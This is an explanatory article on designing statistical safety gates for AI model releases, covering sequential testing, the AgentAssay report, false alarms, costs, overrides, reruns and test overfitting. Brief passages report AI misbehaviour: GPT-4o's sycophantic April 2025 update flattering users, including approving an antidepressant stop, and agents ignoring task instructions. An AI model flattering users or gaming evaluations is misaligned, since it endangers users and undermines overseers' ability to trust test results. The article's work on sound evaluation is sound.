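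Most teams run trials in parallel, so they can't check the ratio after each one, but they can check it after every batch of 20. Wald's argument still holds because it depends only on the ratio when testing stops, though the team may run up to 19 more trials than it needed. Arviv and colleagues use a related method designed for batches, which sets a stricter threshold at each check. On results from 206 vision-language models, they cut the cost of evaluation by 80% by stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points. That margin is of little use for separating a 1% failure rate from a 3% one.

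### What AgentAssay tested

*AgentAssay*, a technical report released in March 2026 by independent researcher Varun Pratap Bhardwaj, is the most detailed published attempt to apply Wald's test to gates for AI agents. In its framework, an agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its pass rate is at or above the required level and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. For example, if the required pass rate is 85%, the result for an agent that passes 45 of 50 trials is inconclusive, because the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. At 180 of 200, the lower end rises just above 85% and the agent passes.

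Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials for $227, using five models and three kinds of agent, which handled online shopping, customer support and writing code. In the main result, sequential testing needed 22 trials where a fixed test used 100, a 78% reduction, but the pass rate was 100% in every comparison. Without failures, a sequential test always stops at the same point, as the medication example does at 72, so the reduction follows from the formula and the choice of 100 trials for the fixed test. The result doesn't show how many fewer trials sequential testing would need for an agent that sometimes fails, or whether it would catch one that had got worse. Bhardwaj had not yet run the experiments with deliberately introduced regressions and promised them for a later version.

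*AgentAssay*'s formulas give an average of about 54 trials, whether the agent passes 90% of the time, as it should, or only 80%. Its worked example gives 34 for the worse agent, but that figure doesn't follow from the formula. A standard test with a fixed number of trials and the same error rates would need about 100. A reduction of roughly half is therefore more realistic than 78%, and it is close to the reduction in the medication example.

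The broader claims are weaker:

- **Savings of 100%.** The full system reaches this figure by analysing stored records of earlier runs, with no new trials. *AgentAssay* itself acknowledges that detecting a regression requires runs of the new version. Stored records can show that the old version broke a rule, but they can't clear a new candidate for release.
- **A detection rate of 86%.** Bhardwaj compared "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise things like the tools an agent used and the length of its output, and reports that they detected changes 86% of the time where pass/fail testing detected none. But the experiment introduced no regression to detect. If the two sets of runs came from the same unchanged agent, the 86% would be a false-alarm rate. Even a real change in output length wouldn't necessarily make the agent less safe.
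- **The number of trials.** The comparison had 25 independent repetitions for each of ten pairs of model and scenario. At 100 trials each, the fixed test alone would have needed 25,000 trials, over three times the total for the whole study. The repetitions therefore can't all have used fresh trials.

The three verdicts and Wald's test come from much older statistics, so they don't depend on these results. A team can reasonably adopt both, but it should calculate the savings for its own failure rates.

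### When the result is inconclusive

Under *AgentAssay*'s rules, one failed case fails the suite, and the candidate passes only if every case passes. If no case fails but at least one is inconclusive, the release goes to manual review instead of being blocked. Bhardwaj's reason is that teams may prefer to accept an uncertain result with human oversight than to hold up every deployment. The software returns a separate code for this outcome, which a team can configure as a warning, but if nobody acts on the warning, an inconclusive result has the same effect as a pass.

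How often a test ends inconclusively depends heavily on the cap on trials. *AgentAssay* recommends at most 30 per scenario for typical pipelines. With that cap, every candidate in the medication example's sequential test would either fail or get an inconclusive result, because even a perfect candidate needs 72 trials to pass. If inconclusive results didn't block deployment, a developer could get almost any model through by setting the cap low enough.

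Suppose the team caps the sequential test at 181 trials. It will still be undecided about 13% of the time for the good model and 8% of the time for the bad one. The treatment of those cases changes the errors considerably:

| If the test is undecided after 181 trials | Blocks the good model | Passes the bad model |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 16% | 4% |
| Pass | 3% | 12% |
| Pass with four failures or fewer, otherwise block | 4% | 7% |

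The last option works well for ordinary harms because it always gives a verdict and the team knows the error rates before testing starts. For severe harms, an undecided result should block deployment, because the developer can run more trials while users can't do anything about the risk. The team has to write the plan for those extra trials before the first run and keep the earlier failures in the count. Otherwise it could keep retrying until it gets a pass.

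A manual review can't replace the extra trials. A pharmacist who reads three failed transcripts can tell whether the replies were dangerous and whether the grader was right, but not whether the model fails 1% or 5% of the time. If the pharmacist finds one reply that would have put the user in immediate danger, the team may decide to block the deployment regardless of the failure rate. If all three failures are real but mild, the result is still inconclusive.

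## What noisy checks cost

The false-alarm rates in the comparison of blocking rules apply to a single test case. A gate with dozens of cases gives a good candidate dozens of chances to fail by accident. Each accidental failure costs a delay, an investigation and often a new set of trials, and it makes people a little more likely to ignore the next failure. (The candidates, gates and dollar costs in the worked examples are illustrative.)

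### How small error rates multiply

Suppose each case raises a false alarm 1% of the time, independently of the others, and one failed case blocks the release. A good candidate gets through a gate of *m* cases only if none of them raises a false alarm, so:

**chance of a false block = 1 − (1 − false-alarm rate per case)^m**

If each case wrongly blocks a good candidate 1% of the time, a gate with 50 cases blocks 39% of good candidates, and one with 200 cases blocks 87%. Many sensible rules have a higher error rate. The rule that allowed four failures in 181 trials blocked the good medication model about 4% of the time, so a gate with 50 such cases would block it 84% of the time. This is a worst case because it assumes that the candidate fails 1% of trials on every case, the most the team accepts. On a case where the candidate fails only 0.1% of trials, the same rule would raise a false alarm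 less than once in 100,000 checks. The rate of false alarms therefore depends more on how many cases are close to their limits than on the total number of cases.

*AgentAssay* handles the problem with a Holm-Bonferroni correction. For each case, the team calculates a p-value, the chance of a result at least this bad if nothing had got worse, and sorts the cases from the smallest p-value to the largest. To keep the chance of even one false alarm across a 50-case suite at or below 5%, the team counts the first case as a failure only if its p-value is at most 5% ÷ 50, or 0.1%. The second p-value must be at most 5% ÷ 49, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

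Requiring more failures before blocking, though, makes each case more likely to miss a bad model. In the medication example, the team could block at eight failures in 181 trials instead of five. A check with fifty cases would then block the good model only about 3% of the time, but each case would miss the bad model 31% of the time, up from 5%. To keep both errors low, the team would need 336 trials per case, nearly twice as many, with up to ten failures allowed.

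All of this assumes that the cases fail independently, which is rarely quite true. If the cases failed only when the provider's server had trouble, and all 50 then failed together, a 1% failure rate per case would block only 1% of good candidates. The average number of failed cases per release would be the same as with independent failures.

In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of clustering in 24 ordinary Java projects, running each project's test suite 10,000 times. Of 810 flaky tests, 75% belonged to groups that tended to fail in the same runs, with an average of 13.5 tests per group. The main causes were network trouble and unstable external services. If a gate of 200 cases had the same pattern, and the cases in each group always failed together, it would block about 46% of good candidates instead of 87%. Tests in real groups don't always fail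 together, so the true figure would be between the two.

Live-model tests also share servers and networks, but chance variation in token sampling affects each case independently. Grader errors are a shared cause of failure that is harder to deal with. If the grader misreads a candidate model's warmer tone, it can fail 20 cases at once and fail them again on every rerun. That looks just like a serious regression, so a large number of failures doesn't rule out a fault in the test.

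### How often a block is real

Suppose 2% of candidates have a real regression and the gate catches 80% of them. Of 1,000 candidates, 20 are bad and the gate blocks 16. If the gate also blocks 39% of the 980 good ones, that adds 382 false blocks, and only 16 of the 398 blocks, or 4%, are real. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, there are about ten false blocks and 62% of all blocks are real. In general:

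**share of blocks that are real = (b × d) ÷ [b × d + (1 − b) × f]**

Here *b* is the share of candidates with a regression, *d* is the share of those candidates the gate catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate of the whole gate.

A pass means about the same with either gate. Of the candidates that pass, 0.7% have a regression with the noisy gate and 0.4% with the quieter one, compared with 2% of candidates before testing. The noise mostly makes a block weaker evidence of a regression, and a block is the result that people have to act on.

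The share of blocks that are real also depends on how likely the change was to cause a regression. If 20% of candidates had a regression, 34% of the noisy gate's blocks would be real. A forced move to a provider's new model is probably much riskier than a corrected typo in the system prompt, so a failed gate should worry the team more after the model change. To estimate these shares for its own releases, the team has to record the cause it eventually finds for every block.

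### Ignored failures at Google

In 2016, John Micco of Google published figures on the company's software tests. They are old and don't cover live-model tests, but they show what happens when engineers work with unreliable checks for a long time. About 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result, and almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. About 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. Micco wrote that it was "quite common" for people to ignore real failures in flaky tests because so many earlier failures had been false, and he compared this to airline pilots who had ignored an alarm on the Boeing 737.

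The 84% can include real failures, because a flaky test can also fail for a real reason. If the failures in stable tests were real, at least 16% of the changes were real. Engineers were already ignoring failures, even though that share is four times the one in the noisy example above.

Micco also described an average project with about 1,000 tests that all had to pass before release. At a 1.5% failure rate, about 15 would fail on each attempt. If the tests failed independently, a clean run would happen about once in four million attempts. Google did release software, so the failures must have been concentrated in certain tests, or engineers must have rerun failing tests until they passed. Google put a lot of effort into repairs, but new flakiness appeared about as fast as engineers removed it.

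Listfield (2017), in *Where do our flaky tests come from?*, looked for patterns in about 4.2 million Google tests. In one week, 0.5% of small tests were flaky, compared with 1.6% of medium tests and 14% of large ones. Size predicted flakiness better than the choice of tool did. Tests that controlled a web browser or an emulated phone had a bad reputation, but they also tended to be large. Listfield warns that correlation is not causation, and advises engineers to consider what a minimal test would look like before writing a large one.

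That advice probably carries over to live models. If the harm is in what a chatbot writes, a test that grades one reply has fewer parts that can fail than one that runs an agent through 40 steps in a container. But a short test can't show whether the agent would delete a customer's records at step 35, so some of the most important safety tests will be large.

### Delay and investigation

In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026), Ge and Zhang studied nearly 4.9 million builds (automated runs of a project's tests and related jobs) from 1,960 open-source Java projects. They found 52,610 builds that someone had rerun, excluding reruns caused by GitHub's approval rules. About 68% of these contained a job that both passed and failed on the same code. Developers are more likely to rerun a failure they already suspect, so this doesn't mean that 68% of all failures are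 false.

Builds with a rerun took an average of 19 hours to reach a final result, compared with 0.3 hours for the rest. The 19 hours include the time before anyone noticed the failure and started the rerun, and a few very long waits pull the average up. The median was two hours for builds with a rerun and two minutes for the rest. In 29% of the flaky builds, the result changed only after two or more reruns, and in extreme cases it took 20.

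A few shared parts can cause much of the noise. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenStack, a large family of open-source cloud computing projects, and found 1,651 flaky jobs. The 371 that were flaky in more than one project accounted for 61% of the flaky builds. In a gate for a live model, the shared grader and the simulated user are the obvious parts to check first, because fixing either can improve many cases at once.

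Estimates of the cost of investigation vary widely. Parry and colleagues cite an industrial case study in which developers spent up to 1.28% of their time repairing flaky tests, at a cost of $2,250 a month. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate of $7.2 million for investigating false failures in a single Microsoft product. Both totals depend heavily on the size of the project, so neither is much use to another team.

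The time per failure is easier to carry over. *FlakyGuard* (2025), a paper on a tool that automatically repairs flaky tests, asked 19 developers how much time each repair had saved them. Eleven said a working day or less, and eight said one to four days. These are guesses about work the developers didn't have to do, but a day per failure seems a reasonable planning figure. At that rate, the 382 false blocks in the earlier example would take one engineer about a year and a half, while the ten from the quieter gate would take two weeks. A safety failure may also need a pharmacist or another expert to read the transcripts.

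### The price of trials

More trials reduce both kinds of error, but someone has to pay for them. *AgentAssay* puts the price of one full check at $25,000 to $75,000. It assumes 50 scenarios with 100 trials each, and $5 to $15 for each complex agent run on a frontier model. The price per run is an assumption, and elsewhere the same report gives a range of 1 cent to $1 per trial. In its own experiments, a check with 100 trials cost an average of 29 cents, so 50 of them would cost about $14. Those trials were short, with averages of about 100 to 560 tokens depending on the model. (The study's total bill works out at about 3 cents per trial, ten times as much, but still far below $5.)

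Other projects have measured the cost of longer runs. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, or $1.84 per run. *AutoformBench* (2026) had nine models translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Its 3,069 runs cost $125,606, or about $41 each.

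| Type of trial | Cost per trial | Cost of 5,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Short agent tasks, measured by *AgentAssay* | $0.003 | $14 |
| Mixed agent tasks, measured by Kapoor and colleagues | $1.84 | $9,200 |
| Complex agent runs, assumed by *AgentAssay* | $5–15 | $25,000–75,000 |
| Advanced mathematics, measured by *AutoformBench* | $41 | $205,000 |

The $25,000 to $75,000 estimate is therefore plausible for long agent runs but far too high for short conversations. The medication chatbot is near the cheap end. Even 336 trials on each of its gate's 50 cases, or 16,800 trials in total, would cost only about $50 at the lowest price in the table. A simulated user and a model grader would add to that, but probably not enough to justify running only a few trials per case.

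The cost of evaluating agents can limit how much a team tests. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of roughly $800 to evaluate one agent on eight public benchmarks, so running all eight ten times would cost about $8,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the average price of running SWE-bench Verified has stayed roughly constant, but for some models it has risen to thousands of dollars. Failed runs can also cost more than successful ones. In *AutoformBench*, failures averaged $57 and successes $28, probably because the models worked longest on the problems they couldn't solve. A safety test may show the opposite pattern, since an agent that refuses at the first step costs very little.

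### Running fewer questions

A team can save money by running only part of its suite. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, September 2026) tested this on a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The full benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours. The study used records of 574 runs over 52 days, the first half to calibrate several ways of choosing questions and the second half to see how closely each partial run would have matched the full score.

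With 200 questions, the best method was adaptive, choosing each question based on the results so far, and came within 1.03 percentage points of the full score on average. A fixed set spread across the range of difficulty was off by an average of 1.40 points, and a random selection by 1.79. She and Lin deployed the fixed sets, in sizes from 100 to 400, because they were simpler to run and allowed direct comparisons on the same questions over time.

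These results cover only scores and rankings. She and Lin state that they did not directly measure regression detection or release-gate decisions, and they leave missed regressions and false alarms to future work. This is a serious gap for a safety gate, because a one-point error on 519 questions equals about five questions, and a hard fail may depend on a single question. If a regression affected one question at random, a subset of 200 would have a 61% chance of leaving it out. A fixed subset would keep missing it at every release until someone changed the subset or ran the full benchmark.

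Caching, another method in the study, is even less suitable. It skips questions whose results have hardly changed in the past week and fills in the usual verdict. Even when it skipped only questions with the same verdict every time, the average error was 0.81 points, or a net error of about four questions per run. In a safety gate, caching would skip the questions the model has always passed, and a failure on one of those would reveal a new fault.

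Smaller test sets make sense for checking everyday prompt edits and for tracking an overall score between releases. The check before a release should run every case that can block it, at least for severe harms.

### When a block is worth its cost

A needless block and a miss have different costs, so the team has to compare them. Let *p* be the probability of a real fault, given the gate's result and everything else the team knows. Blocking has the lower expected cost when:

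**p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a needless block**

Solving for *p* gives the probability at which blocking becomes worthwhile:

**p > cost of a needless block ÷ (cost of a needless block + cost of a miss)**

Suppose a needless block costs $20,000 in delay and staff time. If missing an ordinary harm would cost $60,000, the team should block when the probability of a fault is above 25%. If missing a severe harm would cost $2 million, the threshold falls to 1%. A block from the noisy gate has a 4% chance of being real, which is enough to justify stopping the release for the severe harm but not for the ordinary one. A block from the quieter gate has a 62% chance of being real, which is enough for both.

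A team should do this calculation when it sets the gate's rules. The table shows the expected cost per 1,000 candidates, again assuming 20 regressions, of which the gate catches 16. It leaves out the cost of fixing real faults, which the team would eventually have to fix anyway.

| | No gate | Noisy gate (39% false alarms) | Quieter gate (1% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm, $2 million per miss | $40 million | $15.6 million | $8.2 million |
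| Ordinary harm, $60,000 per miss | $1.2 million | $7.9 million | $0.4 million |

Even the noisy gate has benefits that far outweigh its drawbacks for the severe harm, but it is much worse than no gate for the ordinary harm. The check should therefore stay advisory there until the team has reduced the noise.

The rule depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a needless block. Teams can more easily agree that a miss is about 100 times as bad as a needless delay than agree on a dollar figure for the harm to a patient who stops an antidepressant because a chatbot approved, which nobody can price exactly. A needless block harms users as well as the developer if the candidate contains a safety fix, because users have to wait for it. A miss does less harm if the team would notice the fault within hours and could restore the old version.

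The case for tolerating false alarms assumes that people act on every block. If the team randomly dismissed half of the noisy gate's blocks as probable noise, it would release eight of the 16 bad candidates the gate had caught. The expected cost for the severe harm would rise from $15.6 million to $27.8 million. A gate that caught only 60% of regressions would cost $16.2 million if it had a 1% false-alarm rate and the team acted on every block. In this example, the noisy gate becomes more expensive than the less sensitive one once the team wrongly dismisses more than about 2% of the noisy gate's blocks.

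Micco doesn't say how often Google's engineers ignored real failures, or how quickly that habit grew as false alarms became more common. A team can't look up a safe false-alarm rate, but it can count how often people override a block and how many of those overrides turn out to be wrong.

Running more trials can also reduce false blocks. In the worst case for the 50-case medication gate, going from 181 to 336 trials per case cuts the false-block rate from 84% to 3% without letting more bad models through. At $20,000 per false block, that saves about $16,000 per good candidate. The 7,750 extra trials would cost about $22 at the price of short replies and $14,000 at the average price Kapoor and colleagues paid, so they would be worth running at either price. At $5 to $15 each, they would cost $39,000 to $116,000, which is more than they would save, and the team would do better to fix the grader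 or let fewer cases block deployment.

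## What to do when the gate fails, and how to keep it valid

When a gate blocks a candidate, the team has to work out whether the model, the test or chance was responsible, usually with a release date close. Drug manufacturers have the same problem when a batch fails a laboratory test. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2006), guidance from the US drug regulator that the FDA revised in 2022, tells them to look for laboratory error first and to fix the number of retests in advance. Most of the procedure carries over to live models. (The medication figures and the policies for AI teams in this section are illustrative.)

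### One failed gate, step by step

Suppose the medication case allows four failures in 181 trials, and the grader flags eight of the candidate's replies.

The team first saves all 181 transcripts, the grader's explanations, the server logs, and the exact versions of the model, system prompt, simulated user and grader. The team can regrade a saved reply later, but rerunning the conversation would probably produce a different reply.

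An engineer then looks for faults in the test itself. In one flagged trial, the simulated user left the scenario and claimed that the doctor had already approved the plan. The engineer discards that trial and runs a replacement, which passes. The FDA allows a laboratory to discard a result only if the laboratory has documented an event that can reasonably explain it. By that standard, a guess that the server was busy would not be enough. The engineer checks the passing trials too, because a timeout can produce an empty reply that counts as a pass, and checking only the failures would bias the results toward passing.

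Next, a pharmacist reads the seven remaining flagged replies, mixed with 40 that passed, without seeing the grader's verdicts. One flagged reply expresses gladness about the user's recovery but clearly advises against stopping, so it should have passed. The other six are real failures. The task instructions can also be at fault. Anthropic describes tasks in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told agents to reach a certain score but the grading required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

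Six failures are still too many. The team's written plan now calls for 181 more trials on the candidate and 181 on the baseline, alternating between them in the same hours, with the same checks. The candidate passes if it has eight failures or fewer across both of its runs. It fails five more times, for a total of 11 failures in 362 trials, so the team blocks it.

The baseline fails twice in its 181 trials. If the two versions were equally safe, the baseline would come out ahead by at least this much about 14% of the time, so the comparison suggests a regression but doesn't establish one. If the baseline had failed eight times, the likely cause would be something both versions share, such as a change on the provider's server. Users of the deployed version might then already be affected, so the team should escalate the result as an incident. The team should also escalate if crashes spoil too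 many trials for it to reach a verdict.

### Why the number of reruns has to be fixed

FDA inspectors found that some firms repeated a test until it passed and then ignored the failures, a practice the FDA calls "testing into compliance". The table shows the chance that a model with a given failure rate would pass the medication gate under this practice and under the planned rerun.

| Procedure | 1% (good) | 3% | 5% (bad) |
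|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 181 trials | 96% | 37% | 5% |
| One planned rerun, with all failures counted | 99% | 42% | 5% |
| Up to three runs, accepting any pass | over 99.9% | 74% | 14% |
| Up to ten runs, accepting any pass | over 99.9% | 99% | 40% |

The planned rerun cuts false alarms from about 4% to under 1% and barely changes the misses. Rerunning until the candidate passes has the same flaw as retrying a single trial, because only failures are rerun. The team's reported 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% would then be false.

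The FDA does describe a case in which a firm might release a batch after an unexplained failure. The drug's measured strength must be between 90% and 110%. The first reading is 89.5%, and seven retests all come out close to 99%. The retests are convincing because the sample is uniform, so they all measure the same thing. Seven passes after a failure would be much weaker evidence for a chatbot, since a model with a 5% failure rate passes seven trials in a row 70% of the time. A chatbot's failed trial is more like a defective tablet than a measurement error, and when a test measures how much the tablets in a batch differ, the FDA warns that an outlier "may in fact be an accurate result of a nonuniform product".

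### Who may override a block

An override is a decision to release a candidate despite a valid block. Discarding real failures as infrastructure errors has the same effect without anyone having to sign off on an override.

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority would be able to waive a technical standard, and it would decide what counted as an anomalous event. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. According to SpaceRef, NASA set up such an authority in its Chief Engineer's office.

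A small AI team can follow the same principle without a new department. The release manager explains the consequences of a delay, and someone who isn't responsible for the deadline decides whether to block the release. A release manager deciding alone would feel the effects of a block immediately, while the harm from a missed problem would fall on users and might never be discovered. An independent reviewer may have the opposite bias, because blocking a release has no downside for them. The team should therefore count needless blocks as well as bad overrides.

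The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides these roles for the most severe risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The executives who make the final decision are presumably also responsible for the schedule, so most of the independence has to come from the board. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

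An override needs the same record as the exceptions in the staged policy. For the medication candidate, the record must include the 11 failures in 362 trials, the estimate of about 300 incidents a month if 10,000 users have this conversation, and a plan to protect those users. An outsider should be able to judge the decision later, so the record should also include the baseline's two failures in 181 trials, any discarded trials with reasons, the case for releasing anyway, and the names of who requested the override and who approved it.

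The override expires after 14 days or at the next release, whichever comes first. The model is already in use by then, so if no repaired version has passed the gate, the team goes back to the previous version.

### Hard fails or judgement

The main argument for an absolute hard fail is that people set the limit before any release depends on it. Once a release has failed, somebody can nearly always find a reason why this failure is different. Some products also leave little room for compromise. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, on Google's approach to running online services, calls 100% the wrong reliability target for almost everything but makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes, and advice on insulin doses is closer to those exceptions.

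The argument for judgement is that a fixed rule can produce results nobody wanted. Many online services have an error budget, an allowance of failures for a given period, and stop releasing new versions once they have used it up. Google Cloud (2018) points out that one major outage could use up a month's budget in a day and freeze releases for the whole month, which may not be acceptable in practice. It suggests at least slowing releases drastically. Similarly, a safety gate might block a candidate that fixes a more dangerous fault than the one that made it fail.

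A team can deal with much of this by writing the exceptions into the rule. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) halts all releases of an online game that has exceeded its error budget, except security fixes and highest-priority repairs. It sends disputes to the chief technology officer and names an approver and a review date.

An exception written down in advance can still be a bad one. Fortune (2025) reported that, under its revised framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The release may well add less harm in that situation, but the model is no safer.

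For severe harms, a hard fail with a few narrow exceptions is probably the better choice. One such exception is a candidate that fixes a worse problem in the deployed version. People still have to judge whether the test was valid and whether an exception applies, but they don't reconsider how much harm is acceptable. For ordinary harms, an override with a record and an expiry date is enough.

### Quarantine and demotion

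Quarantine, a milder step than demotion, suspends a test's power to block while somebody repairs it. In 2016, Google had a tool that automatically quarantined a test once it became too flaky and filed a bug report for the developers. Micco warned that this could easily hide a real bug in the product.

Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) describes a more refined measure. Engineers at the company, now called Meta, assumed that every test is flaky to some degree and estimated how flaky each one is from its ordinary results. Their model has two unknowns. One is the chance *b* that the code or an outside service is broken, in which case the test always fails. The other is the chance *f* that the test fails although nothing is broken, and this is the flakiness score. If the system retries each failure once, the possible results have these probabilities:

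- pass: (1 − b)(1 − f)
- fail, then pass: (1 − b) × f × (1 − f)
- fail twice: b + (1 − b) × f²

Software then finds the values of *b* and *f* that best fit the test's history and estimates the uncertainty in each value. If a test's score rises, its owner gets a ticket. If the test gets much worse or the owner doesn't repair it in time, the system stops running it on code changes.

The method assumes that "a failure is merely a hint to run the test again", which is wrong for a live model. Suppose a chatbot gives in to 15% of users who argue. The case passes 85% of the time, fails and then passes 12.75% of the time, and fails twice 2.25% of the time. Those figures fit *b* = 0 and *f* = 15% exactly, so the score attributes all of the misbehaviour to the test. If the rate rose from 2% to 15% in a new version, a team that copied Facebook's policy could remove the test because the model had become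 more dangerous.

A better way to measure the test's own noise is to replace the chatbot with a script that returns stored replies that experts have judged safe. Any failure must then come from the grader or the environment. Facebook makes a similar comparison with the simplest possible test in the same framework, which fails well under 1% of the time for small tests but up to 10% for some large ones. If the stored replies almost never fail and the live model fails 15% of the time, the test is working.

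Even in ordinary software, flaky tests catch many real faults. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) studied 10,000 builds of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Tests that had been flaky at some point revealed more than a third of the regressions. When established prediction methods labelled a test flaky, they were right about 99% of the time, but ignoring the failures they flagged would have missed about 76% of the regressions. Chromium counts a failure as real only if the test also fails every rerun, up to five. An intermittent bug in the browser therefore counts as flakiness, so flaky tests probably catch an even larger share of real faults.

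Haben and colleagues conclude that developers need to classify individual failures instead of whole tests. *De-Flake Your Tests*, by Ziftci and Cavalcanti, describes a Google tool that helps with this in ordinary code. The tool records which lines of code a flaky test executes in each of 50 runs. It compares each failing run with the passing run that matches it for longest, then shows where the two first diverge. Two developers who had not worked on the code found the reports useful for 68 of 83 flaky tests that other engineers had already repaired. Most of the remaining 15 tests had timed out at arbitrary places.

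Comparing failing runs with safe ones can't identify a faulty line of code in a live model, because the runs diverge at a randomly chosen token. The comparison can still help with agents. If every run that deletes a customer's records first diverges from the safe runs after a search returns nothing, the team can start by investigating how the agent handles empty search results.

Ziftci and Cavalcanti also warn that real failures get lost once flaky tests move into an "optional" suite. A team should therefore quarantine a safety test case, removing it from the gate, only if it has found a fault in the grader, the simulated user or the environment. The quarantined case still runs on every candidate, and a person reads each failure. Quarantine ends after two weeks, when the team either returns the repaired case to the gate or formally demotes it. If the case tests for a severe harm, no release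 goes out during quarantine unless another test or a manual review covers that harm.

### Measuring again after a change

A case that earned its place with one model, prompt and grader has to earn it again when any of these changes.

| What changed | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| The model or its system prompt | The failure rate on each blocking case, and the grader's accuracy on the new version's own replies |
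| The grader or its instructions | The grader's accuracy on labelled replies, and its verdicts on the baseline's stored replies |
| The simulated user or the environment | The baseline, with fresh trials |

A new grader is the easiest of these changes to check, because the stored replies are still valid. If you skip the check and the new grader is stricter than the one used for the baseline, the candidate will look worse even if nothing about the model has changed.

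Some changes, such as an update to the model behind the grader, happen without notice. Laboratories guard against drift by periodically measuring a reference sample with a known value. The FDA says that if the reading is off, they should not use the data from the suspect period. A team can do the same by mixing ten known bad replies and ten known good ones into every gate run. If the grader had started missing half of all bad replies, it would have only a 0.1% chance of catching all ten. A smaller drift, such as from 95% detection to 85%, would often go unnoticed, so the team still needs to run a larger check from time to time.

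### Cases that every model passes

Developers call a test saturated when models have no room left to improve on it. Anthropic notes that a test with a 100% pass rate still detects regressions but can't show progress. In its example, the code-review company Qodo was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's short coding tests missed the model's gains on longer tasks.

A safety gate exists to detect regressions, so the fact that every model passes a case is a weaker reason to remove it. But models may also pass because the case no longer works, so the team should occasionally run it on a chatbot instructed to support whatever the user decides and confirm that the chatbot still fails.

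If the case does work, the team can write a harder variant for the exploratory pack, perhaps one in which the user argues for ten turns. If the case tests for a severe harm, the easy version should still be able to block deployment. If the harm is ordinary, the team might run the easy version less often and use those trials for the harder one.

### How many releases one set of cases can judge

Test cases also lose value as developers tune the model to them. After several rounds of fixes, the chatbot may handle the gate's wording well but other wordings no better than before.

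Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, worked out how much larger a test set has to be to withstand this. Their system tests each new version of a machine-learning model and returns a pass or a fail. If the developers never see the results, 32 versions give the test 32 chances to be wrong. If they see each result before building the next version, there are 2³², or about four billion, possible histories of passes and fails, and each could lead to a different model. The test set has to be large enough to cover all of them:

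**n = [ln(1/δ) + ln(K)] ÷ 2ε²**

Here *ε* is the error allowed in the measured accuracy, *δ* is the accepted chance of exceeding it, and *K* is 32 if the results stay hidden and 2³² if they don't. With *δ* at 0.01%, the test needs this many examples:

| Error allowed | One version | 32 versions, results hidden | 32 versions, results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1,843 | 2,536 | 6,279 |
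| 1 percentage point | 46,052 | 63,381 | 156,956 |

The required test set size grows with the logarithm of *K*, so four billion histories need a test set only about two and a half times as large as 32 hidden results do. These sizes are still far larger than most safety suites. They count separate examples, and 181 trials of one message don't count as 181 examples. They also assume the worst case, in which a developer exploits every result as well as possible. Ordinary tuning probably does less damage.

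In another respect, the formula is too optimistic. It assumes that developers learn only whether each version passed, but they have to read the failed transcripts to repair the model, and they learn much more from those.

Renggli and colleagues offer an arrangement that needs fewer examples when a test rarely changes its verdict. If almost every version fails, the developers can see the results as long as the team replaces the test set after the first pass. Until then, every result is a fail, so the test needs no more examples than it would with hidden results. A release gate that usually passes can do the reverse and replace its cases after the first block. This suits a safety gate well, since a block is also when people read the transcripts.

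They also separate the people who hold the test data from those who build the model, and give used test sets to the developers for practice. In one of their examples, developers produced eight versions of an emotion classifier. The eighth looked best on the developers' own data, but the system chose the seventh, in line with the scores on 5,509 unseen items. A follow-up paper, *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), monitors the overfitting itself. It reports that its method gives the same guarantees as methods based on resampling, with test sets a tenth the size.

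A safety team can keep some test cases permanently, such as the exact conversation from a past incident, because repeating that failure would be inexcusable. Passing those cases shows only that the old fault has not returned, so the team still has to test each fix on unseen messages. If the candidate fails 0.5% of trials on the old messages and 4% on equally difficult new ones, the developers have probably tuned it to the test.

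## Evaluations that did and did not block at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described releases that passed their evaluations and went wrong anyway, and in September 2026 OpenAI held a model back because of its test results. Five episodes, starting with GPT-4o in April 2025, give enough detail to see what the company measured and sometimes which results could block. The three at OpenAI concern safety. The two at Anthropic concern the quality of Claude's answers, but a safety gate could easily have the same weaknesses. (Calculations that go beyond the companies' own figures are illustrative.)

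### GPT-4o, April 2025

The flattering update behind the medication exchange began reaching ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025. OpenAI had followed its usual method of testing many small training changes separately and then combining them into one model. One change rewarded the model for the kind of replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

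OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users. It separately tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health, but had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the deployment process.

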